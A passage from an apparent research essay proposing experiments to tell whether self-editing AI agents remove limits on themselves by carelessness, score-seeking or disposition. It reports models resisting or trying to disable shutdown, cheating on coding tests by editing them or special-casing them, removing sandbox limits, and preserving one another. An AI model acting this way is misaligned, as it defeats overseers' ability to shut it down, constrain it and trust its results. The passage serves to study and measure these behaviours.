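The most informative change would be to deduct points for removing the limit. Nobody appears to have tried this with scaffold edits, and the nearest experiment is about shutdown. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems. Partway through, the model received a message that requesting the next problem would shut down its machine. When instructed in advance to allow the shutdown, the model requested the problem immediately in 84% of 1,000 episodes. In some of the others, it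 tried to disable the shutdown script.

Compliance rose to 100% when the team told the model that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, and it stayed there even when the model was told that a newer one would replace it. Without that instruction, compliance was also 100% when the shutdown came after the model had submitted its answers and resisting could no longer help with the task. A model that tried to avoid shutdown for its own sake should sometimes have resisted there too. With no resistance in 1,000 episodes, the true rate in that set-up is probably below 0.3%.

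Other set-ups have given less clear results. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, reports large differences between models and finds that models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, clearer instructions reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it. Google DeepMind tested those researchers' prompts in its own environment and found them less effective than the prompts it had written itself, so small differences in wording seem to matter a great deal.

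A reader of the Google DeepMind post objected that obedience doesn't show how the model reasoned. The model might recognize that staying on is useful for many goals but give an explicit instruction more weight. One of the researchers replied that trying to finish this task was enough to explain the results. Under both accounts, we would expect no resistance once the task is over, so the experiment is evidence against a survival drive but doesn't show which account is right. The same problem would arise with limits on code. A model that removed limits only when they got in the way would count as score-seeking in the table, even if it did so on every task.

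Stricter prompts have also greatly reduced cheating on coding tasks. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests for existing coding problems to contradict the written instructions. An honest solution can't pass such tests, so every pass counts as cheating. On one set of problems, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under a looser prompt to 1% under the strictest one, while o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. But the strictest prompt also told the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test, so the drop could have come from the firmer rule or from having another way to finish.

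A separate test suggests that some models cheat much less when they have another way to finish. On harder problems from SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues let models end an attempt by flagging the task for human review. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The two OpenAI models apparently did much of their cheating because they had no better way to finish. That fits score-seeking, or a belief that they had to deliver a pass, better than a preference for breaking rules. However, the faulty tests were obstacles in software and did not limit the models themselves.

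The evidence on how visible scoring code affects cheating is mixed. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, hacking was more frequent when the agent could see the checking functions. Yet in Thaman's chains of tasks, cheating jumped at the first step with a hidden check. Hiding a check makes it harder to exploit, but it also prevents an honest model from confirming that its work is good enough. To separate these effects, researchers could show the model its score but not the code that computes it. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests cut successful cheating almost to zero, but this may show only that the models had lost the opportunity, since a model can hardly satisfy a wrong test without knowing what the test demands.

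Researchers could test whether an agent treats its own limits differently from another program's by adapting a method from *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). In that method, a model sees the same performance data in two roles, as the system in use and as its possible replacement. If it opposes the switch in the first role but supports it in the second, the data can't explain the difference. A scaffold version would place the same limit either on the agent or on another program. That program probably shouldn't be an AI, because a model might treat another agent's limits much like its own. According to Fortune (2026), University of California researchers found that models sometimes act to preserve one another.

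Of the changes in the table, researchers have made model swaps most often, but these help least in choosing among the four explanations. All four allow models to behave differently, as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did in how often they disabled the sandbox.

### How far one episode should move an estimate

Suppose someone starts with a 5% probability that a model has a tendency to loosen limits as such (L) and a 95% probability that it is merely careless (C). The model then makes an edit E that removes a limit on its own operation. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of L is

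P(L | E) = P(E | L) P(L) / [P(E | L) P(L) + P(E | C) P(C)]

All the probabilities here are illustrative. If the edit has a probability of 0.5 under limit-loosening and 0.3 under carelessness, then

P(L | E) = (0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95) = 0.025 / 0.310 ≈ 8%

The estimate barely moves because a careless model would often make the same edit. Only the ratio of 0.5 to 0.3 matters, and an edit can look alarming without raising that ratio.

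Now suppose that the model keeps removing the limit even though this lowers its score. A careless model has little reason to do that, so the probabilities might be 0.4 and 0.02. Starting again from 5%,

P(L | E) = (0.4 × 0.05) / (0.4 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95) = 0.020 / 0.039 ≈ 51%

This result depends heavily on the 0.02 probability under carelessness. A model can lose a limit by accident when it rewrites a long file, and if the probability of that were 0.1, the estimate would rise only to 17%. An experiment therefore has to measure how often the model loses a comparable setting that limits nothing.

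### What anecdotes leave out

For most published episodes, even the rise to 8% is too large, because it is calculated as if the model had one chance to remove the limit and took it. A researcher has usually looked through many edits and reported the most striking ones.

Suppose, again for illustration, that a model with the tendency removes limits in 1% of its edits and a careless one does so in 0.5%. In 1,000 edits, the chance of finding at least one example is over 99% in both cases, so learning that an example exists would barely change the 5% estimate. The count would be much more useful, because ten removals in 1,000 edits would raise the estimate to about 27%, while five would lower it to about 1%.

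*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, but her trainers had not worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every interaction with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted many of the signs. The AI Scientist's relaunch may be similar, since the prompt could easily have suggested the command to the model.

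Summerfield and colleagues recommend that researchers who publish an example of a behavior also report how often it occurred and under what conditions. They also suggest testing whether alarming behavior still occurs when the cover story is innocuous. For example, a model that may waver between conflicting instructions about shutdown might waver just as much between conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend.

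One well-documented anecdote can still refute a claim that a model never does something, and it can help researchers decide what to count. Reporting bias can also hide bad behavior, because an edit that raises the score only slightly attracts less attention than one that produces a perfect score.

Wang and colleagues supply some of the missing denominators by auditing whole runs. They report 166 findings for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 425 for Hyperagents across all the iterations they examined in the systems' main runs. But the audit doesn't measure how often a careless model would produce such findings, which is the most important number for the calculation above.

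### Whether intent matters if the harm is the same

Some people may argue that motives are irrelevant because the harm is the same either way, as a commenter did about the AI Scientist. *Lessons from a Chimp* also warns against reading too much intention into a model's behavior.

The argument is largely right about containment. Thaman tested a set of protections that included stricter checks on submissions, protected files and less access to information the task didn't require. Across all the models, the exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed hardly changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after), and nobody had to find out why any of the models cheated. A log stored outside the agent's reach would likewise be safe from both careless and deliberate edits.

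The explanation matters for prediction because it determines which other changes will help. A comment explaining the limit's purpose should stop a model that had overlooked it. If the model is seeking a higher score, the developers may have to change what the score rewards. Neither change would do much about a tendency to remove limits simply because they are limits. Google DeepMind similarly distinguishes accidents, which come from ambiguous instructions, from misalignment, in which a model pursues its own agenda.

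Containing an agent also requires some prediction of how it will cheat. In ImpossibleBench, making the tests read-only worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing them. It didn't prevent other methods, such as recognizing a particular test and returning the expected answer. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, so a developer who had studied only Opus might have trusted the protection too much.

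### Old models and small edits

GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made most of the edits in the best-known episodes, and both are far less capable than current models. They may have been too weak to have any aims about limits or successors, in which case their edits can't reveal such aims.

This is a good objection to future-shaping, which demands the most of a model. Limit-loosening demands much less, because a model could do it without any plan or any view about being limited. It could have picked up the habit from programmers who raise a timeout whenever a test fails. Even weak models can have such habits, which may matter more once stronger models share them.

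The objection also makes good behavior by weak models less reassuring. A model might leave a limit alone only because it can't work out how to remove it. *SchemeArena* (2026) addresses this by testing separately whether agents scheme unprompted and whether they can scheme with guidance. A scaffold experiment could do the same by asking the model outright to remove the limit. If the model often fails, a low rate of unprompted removals is weak evidence about its inclinations.

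Newer, more capable models may cheat more or less than older ones, so an estimate for one generation may not hold for the next. On Zhong and colleagues' altered SWE-bench problems, more capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The newer Claude models may have been better trained not to cheat.

Another objection is that how a model edits a scaffold is little evidence of how it would edit its weights or values. Changing a file viewer is ordinary programming, which models have learned from huge numbers of examples, and it doesn't affect the model's values. A model might be careless with timeouts and very careful with its own training, or the other way round.

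How much carries over from editing tools to training the model probably depends on the tendency. A training script is also code with a score and some limits, so score-seeking could easily appear there too. Zelikman and colleagues point out that developers could add fine-tuning services to a loop like theirs, which would let it change the model as well as the code. A tendency to protect its current values might never show up in edits to tools, so its absence there would be almost no evidence about what the model would do if someone asked it to change those values.

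Researchers could test this by giving the same models a scaffold to edit and a script for training a small model, with similar limits in both, and recording how often each model removes the limits. With 13 models, as in Thaman's benchmark, a correlation of about 0.55 or more between the removal rates for the scaffold and the script would be hard to attribute to chance. The test would cover only scripts that train other models, but it would measure the link between scaffold code and training code instead of inferring it by analogy.

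### Whether model and scaffold can share a disposition

The discussion so far has treated the disposition as something the model either has or lacks. The fall in reward hacking that Srikanth and colleagues measured suggests that the scaffold matters too.

A disposition can depend on two things, just as a key's power to open a certain door depends on both the key and the lock. If someone changes the lock, the key loses that power, although the key itself hasn't changed.

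ImpossibleBench shows that which model is more prone to cheating depends on the scaffold. GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time under the looser prompts, but o3 cheated far more often than GPT-5 under the strictest one. Letting the models flag a faulty task also changed GPT-5's behavior much more than Claude Opus 4.1's.

One can still attribute the disposition to the model by stating the scaffold as one of the conditions. For example, GPT-5 tends to cheat on these problems when it has no way to report a faulty test. Describing the disposition this way helps predict what the model will do in a new scaffold.

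In a self-editing loop, the model can change the conditions that affect how often it cheats. It might delete the option to report a problem while tidying its code, and the same weights would then cheat more often. The tendency to cheat therefore belongs to the model and its current scaffold together, and it may differ from one version to the next.

The more useful description depends on what someone plans to do. A company deciding whether to deploy an evolved agent needs the rate for that exact combination of model and scaffold, while a researcher putting the same model in another system needs to know how it behaves across many scaffolds. If a company upgrades the model but keeps the evolved scaffold, the new model will work without any log that an earlier model deleted, even if the new one would never have deleted it.

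### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could test most of these predictions with single edits instead of a full self-improvement loop. Each trial would give a frozen model the code of a small coding agent and ask for one improved version. The code would contain a limit of 30 commands per task and a harmless setting of about the same length that prints a progress message after every 30 commands.

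The prompt would state that removing either setting had the same effect on the score in earlier tests. Any comments on the settings would include equally firm instructions not to change them. The comment on the limit would explain that people review every command, and the one on the progress messages would explain that another team's display uses them.

| Arm | Comment on the settings | Effect of removing either one | What the limit binds | What happens to the new version |
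|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | None | Score rises by 5 points | The agent | Later versions inherit it |
| Marked | Forbids changes and gives the reason | Score rises by 5 points | The agent | Later versions inherit it |
| No gain | Forbids changes and gives the reason | No change | The agent | Later versions inherit it |
| Cost | Forbids changes and gives the reason | Score falls by 5 points | The agent | Later versions inherit it |
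| Other program | Forbids changes and gives the reason | Score falls by 5 points | An ordinary program with no language model | Later versions inherit it |
| No successors | Forbids changes and gives the reason | Score falls by 5 points | The agent | Researchers delete it after one test |

The main outcome would be whether the limit still works. Researchers would run each new version in a sandbox on a task that needs more than 30 commands, and check separately whether the progress messages still appear. Running the code would catch removals that a text search could miss. They would report versions that don't run as a separate group, and record whether each removal appeared in the model's plan.

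The experiment would need 30,000 proposals per model, with 5,000 in each arm. Zelikman and colleagues collected 40,000 across two models and two conditions. Thaman's tasks cost between $5 and $50 per attempt on the most advanced models, but a proposal should be much cheaper because it needs only one reply. If a model removed the harmless setting in 0.5% of proposals and the limit in 1%, researchers would detect the difference about four times out of five with a sample of 5,000. The main comparison would be between these two rates in the cost arm, and researchers should choose it before they see the data.

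Researchers should also make the task look like real work. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* warns that conflicting instructions and accidental hints can produce behavior that is weak evidence of motive. A model may also suspect that it is being tested. In Google DeepMind's experiment with the advance instruction, Gemini questioned whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 89% of the non-compliant episodes. Researchers could use the code of an existing open-source agent and choose benchmark tasks for which the reported score changes are accurate.

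Error would be the best explanation if the limit and the harmless setting disappeared about equally often in every arm, whatever the effect on the score. Both would probably disappear more often in longer files.

A model seeking a higher score would remove the settings often in the unmarked arm, but only at the background rate when removal brought no gain. It should remove both settings, since both have the same effect on the score. If most of the removals already stopped in the marked arm, the model was probably careless about what the settings were for. If they continued there, it was willing to break a rule it had read and whose reason it knew.

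To show a disposition to loosen limits, the model in the cost arm would have to remove the limit clearly more often than the harmless setting. A similar difference in the other-program arm would suggest that the model tends to remove limits in general, while a much smaller one would suggest that it treats its own limits differently.

To attribute the removals to future-shaping, researchers would need to find an excess of limit removals in the cost arm that disappeared when the new version had no successors. Even then, the model might just put less effort into code that is about to be deleted, so they would have to check that it made as many other changes as before. If the model removed no limits in the cost arm but could do so when asked, its true removal rate there would probably be below 0.06%.
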